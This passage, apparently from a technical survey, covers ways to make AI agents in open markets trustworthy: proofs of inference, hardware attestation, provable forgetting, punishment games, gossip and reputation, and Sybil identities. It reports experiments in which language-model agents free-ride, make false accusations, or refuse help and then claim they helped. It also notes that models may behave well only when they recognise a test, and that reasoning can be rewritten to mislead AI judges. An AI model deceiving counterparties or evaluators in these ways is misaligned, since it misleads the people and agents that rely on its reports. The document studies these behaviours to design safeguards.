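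The integer version of a model doesn't behave exactly like the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg found that the two versions agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. A mismatch is therefore no evidence of fraud unless the provider promised the integer version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove ordinary serving without changing it, but a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

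#### Current costs

Proving times have fallen quickly. In January 2025, *TopLoc* (2025) put the time to prove a 2,000-token reply at about 23 days. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, and an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model. The table combines Solberg's figures with those in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Both systems date from November 2026.

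| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token |
| Longest sequence | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 44 tokens per second (4,096 in 92.5 seconds) | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
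| Time to check on one processor core | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The two systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the decision to stop. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default proves a single token, and that a reply somebody has cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. The buyer therefore needs to check exactly what was proved, as well as whether the proof is valid.

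Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Suppose the research job is priced at 10 dollars and the seller's agent takes 50 steps, each with 16,384 tokens of context. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove one such step, so at the same GPU price, proving all 50 would take 5.5 hours and cost nearly 14 dollars, more than the price of the job.

The buyer can reduce this cost by asking for proof of only a sample of the steps. The seller first sends hashes of all 50 steps, and the buyer then picks five at random for the seller to prove, which costs about $1.40. A seller that ran half the steps on a cheaper model is caught with probability 0.97.

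If the weights are public, a buyer with a suitable GPU can check the five steps by rerunning them for less than a cent each, because the integer version always gives the same result. A proof is worth paying for only when the buyer lacks the weights or the hardware.

Approximate checks take even less computation. *TopLoc* records 258 bytes about the model's internal values for every 32 tokens, and a verifier compares this record with the values from its own copy of the model. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider reveal the values along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, checking these values takes 12 milliseconds, whereas an older full proof took 388 seconds to produce. However, each check covers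 only a small part of the computation.

### Choosing between hardware and proofs

| | Remote attestation | Proof of computation |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Which program a genuine chip has loaded | That committed weights turned this input into this output |
| What the buyer must trust | The manufacturer, the chip's physical security and the program's code | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software |
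| Added cost | Up to 7% on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs | 41 to 94 times the cost of running the model |
| Delay | A brief check at the start | Seconds to minutes for each reply |
| Tools and instructions | Covered if the measured program fixes them | Only the text that reaches the model |

*Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), recommends secure hardware for low-stakes dealings today. It reserves cryptography for higher-stakes dealings where the computation is light or the parties can accept the expense. The research job is low-stakes, since a 7% surcharge on its cost of 6 is 0.42.

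Proofs require some trust too. Help Net Security reports that the FlashProve team formally proved the protocol's security but does not guarantee that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match. A proof also doesn't show that the model's input was genuine. If the seller gives its model a forged document, the proof will correctly show that the model summarised it.

### Inspecting information and forgetting it

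Attestation also lets agents promise to forget something, a promise that people cannot keep. A buyer wants to read a report before paying, but after reading it no longer needs to buy it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

The paradox can stop all trade in a market. Suppose only 30% of the finished reports for sale are good. A buyer that cannot look inside will pay at most 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, less than the 6 it costs to produce a good report. Sellers of good reports therefore leave, and buyers, expecting only worthless reports, pay nothing.

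In *Conditional Recall* (October 2025), Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer inspect the goods and then provably forget them if it declines. They illustrate this with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. An agent in an enclave can do the same:

1. The buyer places an agent in an enclave and locks 10 in a smart contract. The seller checks the attestation and reads the program around the agent, which lets out nothing but a decision to buy or not.
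2. The seller encrypts its report so that only the enclave can read it.
3. If the agent decides to buy, the contract pays the seller, and the enclave releases the report once the ledger shows the payment.
4. If the agent declines, the enclave deletes the report and the contract refunds the buyer.

The buyer can now pay 10 for good reports and nothing for bad ones, as far as its agent can tell them apart. The enclave also protects the secret invoices in Di Giovanni and Clifton's scheme for conditional disclosure, because the buyer's program can use the invoices without the buyer seeing them.

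Even an agent's refusal to buy reveals information. Suppose the buyer mainly wants to know whether the report recommends a certain supplier. It can send an agent that declines if the report recommends that supplier and buys otherwise. If the agent declines, the buyer has its answer without paying, and it can send more agents with other questions until one of them buys. The parties therefore need to limit the number of inspections and stop the owner from restarting the enclave to get more. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets, though practical versions also rely on secure hardware.

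Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. In another of their examples, a shop offers the same customer one item on each of two days. The customer's valuation is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A shop that remembers charges 3 on the first day, then 6 if the customer bought and 3 if not. Customers who value the item at less than 6 don't buy on the first day, to keep the later price low, and the shop earns 4.5 on average. A shop that provably forgets its customers charges 5 on both days and earns 5 on average.

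### Decentralised commitment devices

Sun and colleagues argued in 2023 that research on cooperation between AI agents assumed that agents could make credible commitments. Some learning methods, for example, require each agent to know its opponent's true parameters. Owners who want to keep their agents' parameters secret may ask a mediator to vouch for them, but the mediator can take a bribe to misreport the parameters, and no single agent has the evidence to expose it. An agent might also flood the network so that the mediator never receives the others' commitments.

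The proposed alternative was to build commitment devices from cryptography and shared ledgers, and to test agents on them in cryptocurrency markets, where attackers have money to gain. Sun and colleagues distinguished devices that prove an agent behaved correctly from "optimistic" ones, which let agents act and penalise them if someone detects a breach. Most systems in use were optimistic, because proofs could only handle models up to about the size of GPT-2.

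Proofs now exist for models with 32 billion and 400 billion parameters, although producing them still takes many times as much computation as running the model. Crapis, one of Sun's co-authors, later co-wrote the ERC-8183 standard for job escrow, which still relies on an evaluator to judge quality.

ARIA's programme continues this line of work. Its director, Alex Obadia, co-founded Flashbots, the company where Sun worked. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) budgets £49.8 million for tools that let agents deal securely with each other in untrusted environments. The tools should turn an owner's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiate a joint policy with other agents, choose or design a protocol to carry it out, and report back in a form the owner can verify. One intended use is verifiable forgetting, which would let a person show a lender their financial history and know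 that the lender no longer has it after the decision. ARIA deliberately leaves alignment, which it describes as keeping agents' behaviour consistent with their users' preferences, to the AI industry.

The results so far are preparatory. Short exploratory projects ran from December 2025 to February 2026. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one of them, in which Samuele Marro and his team studied whether language-model agents that distrust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own protocols. The main test will be the Arena, a physical site in the UK. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, agents there will run small businesses with real products and payments, while other teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

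### Weak points of attestation

Attestation replaces trust in the seller with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's certification key can certify a fake chip, and a government might be able to compel the manufacturer to do so.

The chip must also resist attacks by the seller's owner. *Conditional Recall* cites attacks from 2016 to 2018 that extract secrets by observing timing or patterns of memory access. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on this kind of hardware. The owner could attempt such attacks if it keeps the machine on its own premises. If an attack costs 1,000 and yields a signing key, the owner can forge evidence for every later job until the manufacturer revokes the key. With a temptation of 6 per job, the attack pays for itself after 167 jobs. Renting the machine from a cloud company keeps the owner away from the chip, but the buyer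 then has to trust that company.

An owner can also cheat without tampering with the enclave. If the buyer pays in advance into the owner's account, the owner can switch the machine off and keep the 10. To prevent this, the payment should go to escrow or to an account that only the attested program controls, and reach the owner only after delivery. Switching the machine off then earns the owner nothing, compared with 4 for honest work.

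Attesting one program doesn't stop the owner from running others, so the buyer should also consider what the owner can do without it. Suppose the attested agent keeps a promise not to sell the report to the buyer's competitors. The owner can still sell them a copy through a second agent, unless every copy that leaves the enclave is readable only by the buyer.

### Known code and unknown conduct

Knowing a short program's code can be enough to predict what it will do. But a neural network's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict from them how the model will act in a new situation. An attested hash therefore shows that the seller runs the same model as before, but not whether that model would cheat if offered more money.

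Testing gives partial evidence. If a model completes 1,000 randomly chosen test jobs without cheating, one can be 95% confident that it cheats on fewer than 0.3% of jobs of that kind. But if every test job paid 10, the result is weak evidence of how the model would act on a job that pays 10,000. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test.

Attestation and proofs make such tests more useful because they stop a seller from submitting one model for testing and using another for the work. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is letting independent evaluators confirm that the model they examine is the one the public gets.

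The model's stated reasoning does not settle the question either. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A proof can show that this text came from the committed weights, but not that it describes what led to the action. An owner that knows buyers read the reasoning could train the model to sound trustworthy, and *Gaming the Judge* has shown that rewritten reasoning can mislead AI judges.

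Proofs of training could add evidence about where the weights came from. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests them on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving the steps it covers takes about 131 seconds for 512 tokens, but developers train large models on trillions of tokens. Even a complete proof would only show how a model was trained, and developers who know how their own models were trained still find behaviour they did not expect.

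A designer can get firmer assurance by limiting what the model can do. Suppose the enclave holds the buyer's money, and a short program there rejects any payment that exceeds 10 or goes to an address other than the agreed escrow contract. Anyone who can read that program and check its attestation knows that the buyer's model cannot spend more than 10 on this job, even if somebody tricks the model. But no such program can guarantee that the seller's model will research the report carefully.

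## Punishment and refusal to deal by other agents

Agents that had no part in a deal can spend their own money to impose a loss on an agent that breaks it, or they can refuse to trade with that agent. Either way, they must learn of the breach and have a reason to act on it, even though it did not harm them.

### Paying to punish

Economists use the public goods game to study punishment that the punisher pays to inflict. Suppose four agents with different owners maintain a shared database. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, the game's money, and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four agents, including the contributor. An agent that keeps a token therefore gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 tokens, while each of the others loses 0.4.

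| | Payoff of one agent | Payoff of each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 |
| That agent contributes nothing, the others 20 | 44 | 24 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |

In the version with punishment, the agents see each other's contributions and can then pay to fine each other. Each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. A fine of 0.6 tokens for each token withheld cancels the gain from withholding it and costs the punishers 0.2. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 12, which the other three can cancel by spending 4 between them, though they spend nothing if the threat of punishment works.

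In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), language models play this game for ten rounds, each instructed to maximise its own score. An owner would probably instruct a trading agent similarly.

### Second-order free-riding

An agent that cares only about its own tokens will not pay to fine a free rider in the last round, because it would get nothing back. It might pay in earlier rounds. If a fine makes the free rider contribute 20 tokens in one later round, each of the other agents gains 8, so any of them would profit even if it paid the full cost of the fine, 4 tokens, alone. But each also gains 8 if another agent pays, so each has a reason to leave the cost of punishment to others, which is called second-order free-riding.

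Suppose the three agents decide independently and each punishes with the same probability. In equilibrium, each must be indifferent between giving up 4 to punish and leaving it to the others. This requires a probability of 0.5 that the other two both stay out. Each then punishes with probability 0.29, and 35% of the time nobody does. With ten potential punishers instead of three, nobody punishes 46% of the time. Adding potential punishers makes punishment less likely here because each has more others to rely on.

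The group could also fine agents that fail to punish, but somebody has to pay to impose those fines too. In Benso's network protocol, agents that carry out a punishment receive a bonus afterwards. The group could instead collect money for fines in advance, in a fund like the one Sigmund and colleagues modelled in 2010. The fund exposes second-order free riders even when there is nobody to punish, since everyone can see who has not paid in. The members must trust whoever decides how to spend the money.

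### Human punishers

People punish more than self-interest can explain. In an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, nobody was grouped with the same person twice, so punishers could not benefit from any improvement in the people they fined. Many still paid to punish, and contributions rose. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) bases its human benchmark on their work and a later study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. In the final round, people contributed an average of 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

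Agents can also punish contributors instead of free riders. A free rider that has lost 12 tokens to fines can spend 4 of its own to take 12 from a contributor. If fines are anonymous, it may not know who fined it and may retaliate against all contributors. Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment of contributors varied considerably between societies. Where it is common, it cancels the incentive to contribute, because contributing more attracts some fines while preventing others.

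### Language models that can punish each other

Whether language models punish usefully is an empirical question, and two studies of the public goods game give different impressions.

#### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to each member, so an agent gains 0.77 by keeping it.

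Members of the group with sanctions had a separate budget of 20 tokens and kept whatever they did not spend. One token could buy a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. The agents could not talk, and the game shuffled their names every round, so no agent could build a reputation. The prompts did not include a goal.

The human figures below come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with the same kind of choice.

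| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Fines per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | Over 99% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
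| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff because its group had no way to enforce cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

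The figures do not establish that sanctions made the other models cooperate. GPT-4o hardly ever fined anyone. GPT-4o-mini chose the group without sanctions 41% of the time and still contributed more than GPT-4o. An agent that intends to contribute may prefer the group with sanctions because it can expect rewards there.

Punishment also reduced payoffs. Llama's contributions should have brought each agent about 51 tokens per round, but each received only 46.8. GPT-4o contributed less but received more, at 48.1. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on fines destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target.

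#### Punishment without a choice of group

Teo tested the effect of punishment more directly by comparing the same models with and without a punishment stage. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each game, four copies of one model played ten rounds with a return of 0.4 per token. Each agent could anonymously assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others, at the usual rate of one to three.

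The last column of the table shows how the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it contributed. A positive number means that agents that contributed more were punished more.

| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
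| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Adding punishment slightly lowered contributions at every size, whereas among people it raised contributions by about twelve tokens. Three of the models punished contributors more than free riders. Retaliation does not explain this, because the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted the punishment it gave in the next. Calling the points "deductions" or "fees" instead of punishment made no consistent difference.

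The study is a working draft by a single author and gives no margins of error for these changes. When the program that read the models' answers could not interpret one, it recorded no punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show. Teo regards the targeting of contributors as a secondary finding that needs replication, since it varied with model size and the wording.

#### What may explain the difference

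The two studies differ in several ways at once. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, agents could choose their group, used mostly rewards, and had a separate budget for sanctions, so they did not have to weigh sanctions against contributions. Teo's agents had only punishment and could not avoid it. Teo thinks the cost of sanctions, not what they were called, lowered contributions in the Qwen experiment.

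The models' ability to plan ahead probably matters too, because a fine deters only an agent that expects it and takes it into account. The Qwen models showed little sign of planning ahead. Even when the prompt announced the final round, after which nobody could punish it, the largest model almost always contributed as much as before. But agents that do plan ahead can work out that they are better off letting another agent pay to impose the fine.

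To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same models the same game and change one feature at a time, such as whether the models can give rewards. Until someone does this, a designer should not expect a punishment option to produce the same result as it does with humans.

Both studies also rely on the game's software to take tokens from whomever the players choose to punish. Independent agents usually have no such mechanism. In an open market, a buyer cannot take money from a stranger's account unless the stranger has posted a bond, but it can refuse to hire the stranger.

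### Refusing to deal

Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others. The usual model is the donation game, in which a donor can pay c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Suppose everyone helps except when they know that the recipient has refused to help in the past. An agent that always helps pays c once and receives b once over a turn in each role, so it earns b − c. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but receives b only from donors that do not know its record. If r is the chance that a donor knows it, that agent earns (1 − r)b on average. Helping is more profitable if

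r > c/b.

Nowak and Sigmund published a rule in 1998 that reputation can sustain cooperation only if the probability of knowing an agent's record exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. For example, if a seller spends 6 to produce a good research report and is paid 10 for it, buyers must know the seller's record with a probability above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, a seller that always cheats spends nothing on the report but loses the 60% of jobs where the buyer knows its record and refuses to deal. It earns an average of 10 × 0.4 = 4 per job, the same as an honest seller, which earns 10 − 6 = 4.

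The rule leaves out the delay before a bad record starts to harm the seller. If δ is the chance that the seller gets an opportunity for another job from any buyer, the condition becomes δr ≥ 0.6.

| Chance of another opportunity (δ) | Share of buyers that must know the record (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 |

A seller with only a 30% chance of working for the same buyer again has too little to lose from that buyer alone to be deterred from a breach. If it has a 90% chance of an opportunity elsewhere, a boycott by other buyers can deter it when two thirds of buyers know its record. The calculation assumes that victims recognise every breach and that the seller cannot return under a new name.

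### When only the victim knows

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a market with no shared records at all. In their donation game, agents alternate between donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice. They prove that if only the two parties see what the donor did, universal refusal is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however much the agents value the future. The argument runs as follows:

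1. If agent A refuses to help agent B, only B sees it.
2. A and B never meet again, so B cannot repay A for either help or refusal.
3. A's later partners know nothing about the refusal, so they treat A the same way in either case.
4. Refusing saves c and has no later cost, so A refuses. The same reasoning applies to every donor in every round.

Step 3 assumes that B's experience never reaches A's later partners indirectly. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows how it could. In that model, agents meet at random in a fixed population and know only what has happened to them. An agent that meets a defector defects against everyone from then on, and its later partners do the same. The number of defectors can double in each round, so in a market of ten agents defection could reach everyone after four rounds. An agent that foresees this may cooperate even with a stranger.

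Zhu and colleagues' result therefore applies best to a market so large that the chain of refusals never returns to A. Contagion is also a poor basis for a real market, because a single false alarm destroys trade for everyone. In addition, an agent that has just met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the breakdown, and Kandori needs extra conditions on the payoffs to rule out that preference.

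### Justified refusals

A public record avoids contagion by letting agents direct punishment at the offender, but it must contain more than a list of who refused whom. Suppose agent B has a bad record and agent A refuses to help it. If every refusal counts against the agent that refused, A now has a bad record too. Agents then have a reason to keep helping cheats, because refusing damages their own standing.

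The rule in Zhu and colleagues' proof for public gossip has this problem. Agents help anyone whom nobody has reported for refusing, and recipients truthfully report what each donor did. When A, who has a clean record, meets B, who has been reported, the rule requires A to refuse. B then truthfully reports the refusal, and A loses all future help. With c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.99, A gives up later benefits of about 199 to save 1. A would do better to help B, so the threat to refuse B is not credible.

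The conclusion that gossip can sustain cooperation if δ is at least c/b still holds. When everyone sees every action, the paper uses a harsher rule under which all agents stop helping each other after the first refusal. The same rule works with truthful gossip, but one breach then ends cooperation for everybody.

A more selective record takes the recipient's standing into account:

| | Recipient has a good record | Recipient has a bad record |
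|---|---|---|
| Donor with a good record helps | Donor's record stays good | Depends on the rule |
| Donor with a good record refuses | Donor's record becomes bad | Donor's record stays good |

In work published in 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that can maintain cooperation and identified eight. All eight treat a good donor's refusal to help a bad recipient as justified. Kandori shows that cooperation can hold if each agent carries a label that its current partner can see and if punishing an offender does not worsen the punisher's label.

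In the research market, declining to hire a seller is not a breach, so the record can leave it out. When a buyer withholds an agreed payment, the record should show what each party had promised, what it had received, and in what order. A record showing only that the buyer did not pay would make an honest buyer that received two pages of guesswork look like a cheat.

### Merchant institutions

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, employed overseas agents whom they could not easily sue. On Greif's account, letters spread news of misconduct, and merchants in the group refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, others could cheat him without harming their own reputations, which is another form of justified refusal.

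Greif also explains why such a boycott can hold even when a cheat offers attractive terms. In the research job, where the buyer pays first, a seller stays honest if the price is at least 6/δ. A seller with a clean record and a 90% chance of further work needs a price of 6.67. A known cheat can expect further work only from the one buyer willing to break the boycott. If the chance of that is 50%, the cheat needs a price of 12. The buyer would have to pay the cheat more for the same assurance, so it prefers to hire someone else, and no second-order free-riding arises. A cheat can overcome this disadvantage by posting a large enough bond, because buyers then no longer rely on the prospect of future work to keep it honest.

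Milgrom, North and Weingast examined the fairs of Champagne in an article of 1990, in which they modelled a private judge with no power to seize property. Two merchants who will never meet again follow these steps:

1. Before trading, each pays the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If neither does, they trade.
3. A merchant who has been cheated can pay to bring a case, but only if he made the inquiry in step 1.
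4. The judge awards damages against a cheat and records any failure to pay.

Suppose that in the research market an inquiry costs each side 0.2, a case costs 1 and the damages are 12. A buyer that has lost its 10 brings a case because it gains 12 − 1 = 11. At δ = 0.9, the seller pays the 12, because an unpaid judgment would cost it future profits of 3.8 × 9 = 34.2. The seller therefore loses more than it gained by cheating. Buyers inquire because they would otherwise have no protection. So each agent has its own reason to check the record, report a breach and avoid known cheats.

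The judge needs no force but is still a trusted third party. A dishonest judge could threaten to record a false judgment against an honest seller, which would pay almost 34 to avoid it. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute the history, arguing that both the Maghribi traders and the merchants at the fairs relied on public courts. If they are right, the models may still be useful, but the medieval examples are weaker evidence that private enforcement works alone.

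### Gossip among language-model agents

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models can enforce cooperation by talking about each other. Nine copies of a model played the donation game for 36 rounds, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers told each agent that the game would continue indefinitely and instructed it to maximise its own long-term payoff. In the gossip condition, each recipient published a message about the donor, choosing a tone anywhere from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read the full log of messages before deciding whether to help.

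The researchers also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 for approval or 0 for disapproval. In another variation, donors could publish their own accounts of what they had done.

| Share of donors that helped | No gossip | Gossip | Agreed one-digit signal | Gossip and donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
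| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 71% |

Gossip increased cooperation for all eight models. Results for the less cooperative models varied widely between the five runs, with standard errors above 20 percentage points for Qwen3 and Gemini.

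Several models did worse with one-digit signals than with messages. Without an agreed meaning for the digits, o4-mini's cooperation fell to 20%. Zhu and colleagues think messages help because they convey a judgement as well as a fact. An agent can also use a message to explain why it refused, which it cannot do with a single digit, but the experiment did not test whether this caused the difference.

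The reasoning models followed the incentives most closely. When the discount factor was 0.1, below the required c/b of 0.2, DeepSeek's reasoning model never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. At 0.5, they helped 80% and 97% of the time, respectively. When the agents knew which round would be the last, these two models almost never helped, even with gossip. GPT-4o mini always helped at a discount factor of 0.1, even though it would have earned more by refusing.

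These results qualify the finding that reasoning models free ride. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, shuffled names prevented agents from earning a reputation by contributing. A reasoning model that defects in that game may cooperate when others can learn what it did.

#### A market with reviews

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues is closer to the research job. Six sellers chose between high quality, which cost them 1, and low quality, which cost nothing. Six buyers could buy a standard product for 1, a customised one for 3, or nothing. A customised product was worth 6 to the buyer if its quality was high and 3 if it was low. In the gossip condition, buyers could review sellers.

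With DeepSeek's reasoning model, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. Kimi-K2's sellers also switched almost entirely to high quality, but only 38% of purchases were customised, and the sellers' average profit fell from 1.05 to 0.76 per round. A seller can give up profit by being honest and gain little in return if buyers are slow to trust the reviews.

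### False accusations

Gossip works as a penalty because agents believe it, so false accusations also do damage. In the donation game with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always helps can expect a total payoff of about 198. If 5% of its good deeds lead to a false accusation that ends all future help to it, the total falls to 54. Temporary boycotts reduce this loss, as they do for false alarms.

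Some models made false statements without being told to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. Qwen3-235B accused a donor of defecting when the donor had helped, and urged others not to cooperate with it.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The ordinary agents compared the public messages with their own experience and gave less help to agents that had repeatedly let them down. This defence works when agents have met enough of the others to recognise a lie, which a buyer that has just entered a large market has not done.

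Letting donors answer accusations by publishing their own reports did not reliably help. Cooperation collapsed for Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, whose donors often refused to help and then claimed that they had. The log then contained two conflicting accounts, and some donors expected the conflict to protect them. The two strongest reasoning models remained cooperative and honest.

#### Reasons to report truthfully

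In Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium, a recipient's payoff does not depend on what it reports, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Even a small bribe could change its message. If writing a report takes any resources, a self-interested victim will stay silent and leave the warning to others, which is another case of second-order free-riding.

In a market, the incentives to lie can be large. At δ = 0.9, losing all future jobs costs an honest seller 36, so a buyer could threaten to denounce the seller unless it returns the 10, and the seller would do better to pay. Competing sellers would also gain from each other's bad reviews.

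A cheated buyer might also let the seller pay it to keep quiet. If the buyer demands more than the 6 that the seller saved, cheating remains unprofitable, so the payment can deter a breach just as damages would. But other buyers receive no warning, and a buyer can also demand money from an honest seller by threatening to accuse it of cheating.

The parties can make lying harder by requiring evidence. In the research market, an accusation could include the signed terms, proof of payment and the signed report, so that other agents can check it. This works for a missing report or an invented quotation. In a dispute about quality, other agents would have the same difficulty judging the report as the jurors and AI judges who would decide an escrow dispute.

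Accusers could post a deposit that they forfeit if a judge rejects their claim. This would discourage false complaints, as in an escrow dispute where the loser pays the jury, but the agents would again have to trust the judge.

Agents without a judge can guard against false accusations by waiting for several before they join a boycott. If each buyer has a 1 in 20 chance of falsely accusing an honest seller, independently of other buyers, the chance that two given buyers both do so is 1 in 400. But if both buyers have the same owner, that owner can make two false accusations as easily as one.

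## Identities that can be multiplied or discarded

On an open network, a new name often takes only a new cryptographic key, so one owner can easily pose as two buyers. An owner can abuse this by using many names at the same time (Sybil identities) or by replacing each name once its record turns bad (whitewashing).

Whitewashing and Sybil identities need different remedies. Limiting each owner to one identity at a time would prevent Sybil identities, but an expelled owner could still discard its old identity and create a new one. A long probation for newcomers slows whitewashing, but an owner can put a hundred identities through probation at once.

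### What cheap names undermine

Exclusion does not punish a seller that can return immediately under a free new name. The seller keeps its future profits, so it gains by cheating however patient it is and however reliably buyers detect a breach.

An owner can also build a good reputation for an agent by creating fake customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs with software and streaming them from fake accounts. In the research market, fake buyers could praise their owner's agent and complain about its competitors.

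Voting fails for the same reason. If nine honest agents vote on whether to expel a cheat, and each name gets one vote, a cheat with ten names outvotes them. If votes depend on staked money instead, as the draw for Schuh's juries does, the cheat gains nothing by splitting its stake among ten names, but wealthy owners have more influence.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed that without a central authority, one party can always pose as many (a Sybil attack), except under unrealistic assumptions about the parties' resources and coordination. Suppose a network tests each name with a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. An owner with a data centre can solve the puzzles for thousands of names. Even an owner with one ordinary computer can solve them for many names, unless all the puzzles must be solved at the same moment. Without a central authority, a designer can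 only make extra names require more resources or limit what their owner gains from them.

### The price of returning

Suppose sellers must pay a fee F to register a name, and buyers expel any seller they catch cheating. A seller that cheats saves 6 immediately. With probability q the buyer notices, and the seller must pay F again before its next job. The expected cost is δqF, so the fee deters cheating only if

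F ≥ 6/(δq).

The table gives the smallest sufficient fee at δ = 0.9.

| Detection probability q | Smallest sufficient fee | Jobs needed to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 66.7 | 17 |

Honest sellers pay the fee too. At q = 0.5, a seller that wants to do only three jobs would earn 12 from them, less than the fee of 13.3, so it doesn't register, and the market loses three deals with a joint gain of 27. At q = 0.1, no honest seller registers, because its expected total profit of 40 is less than the fee. If buyers mistakenly expel honest sellers after one job in twenty, the fee at q = 0.5 rises to 14.8, and an honest seller has to pay it again after each mistake.

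#### Dues instead of a fee

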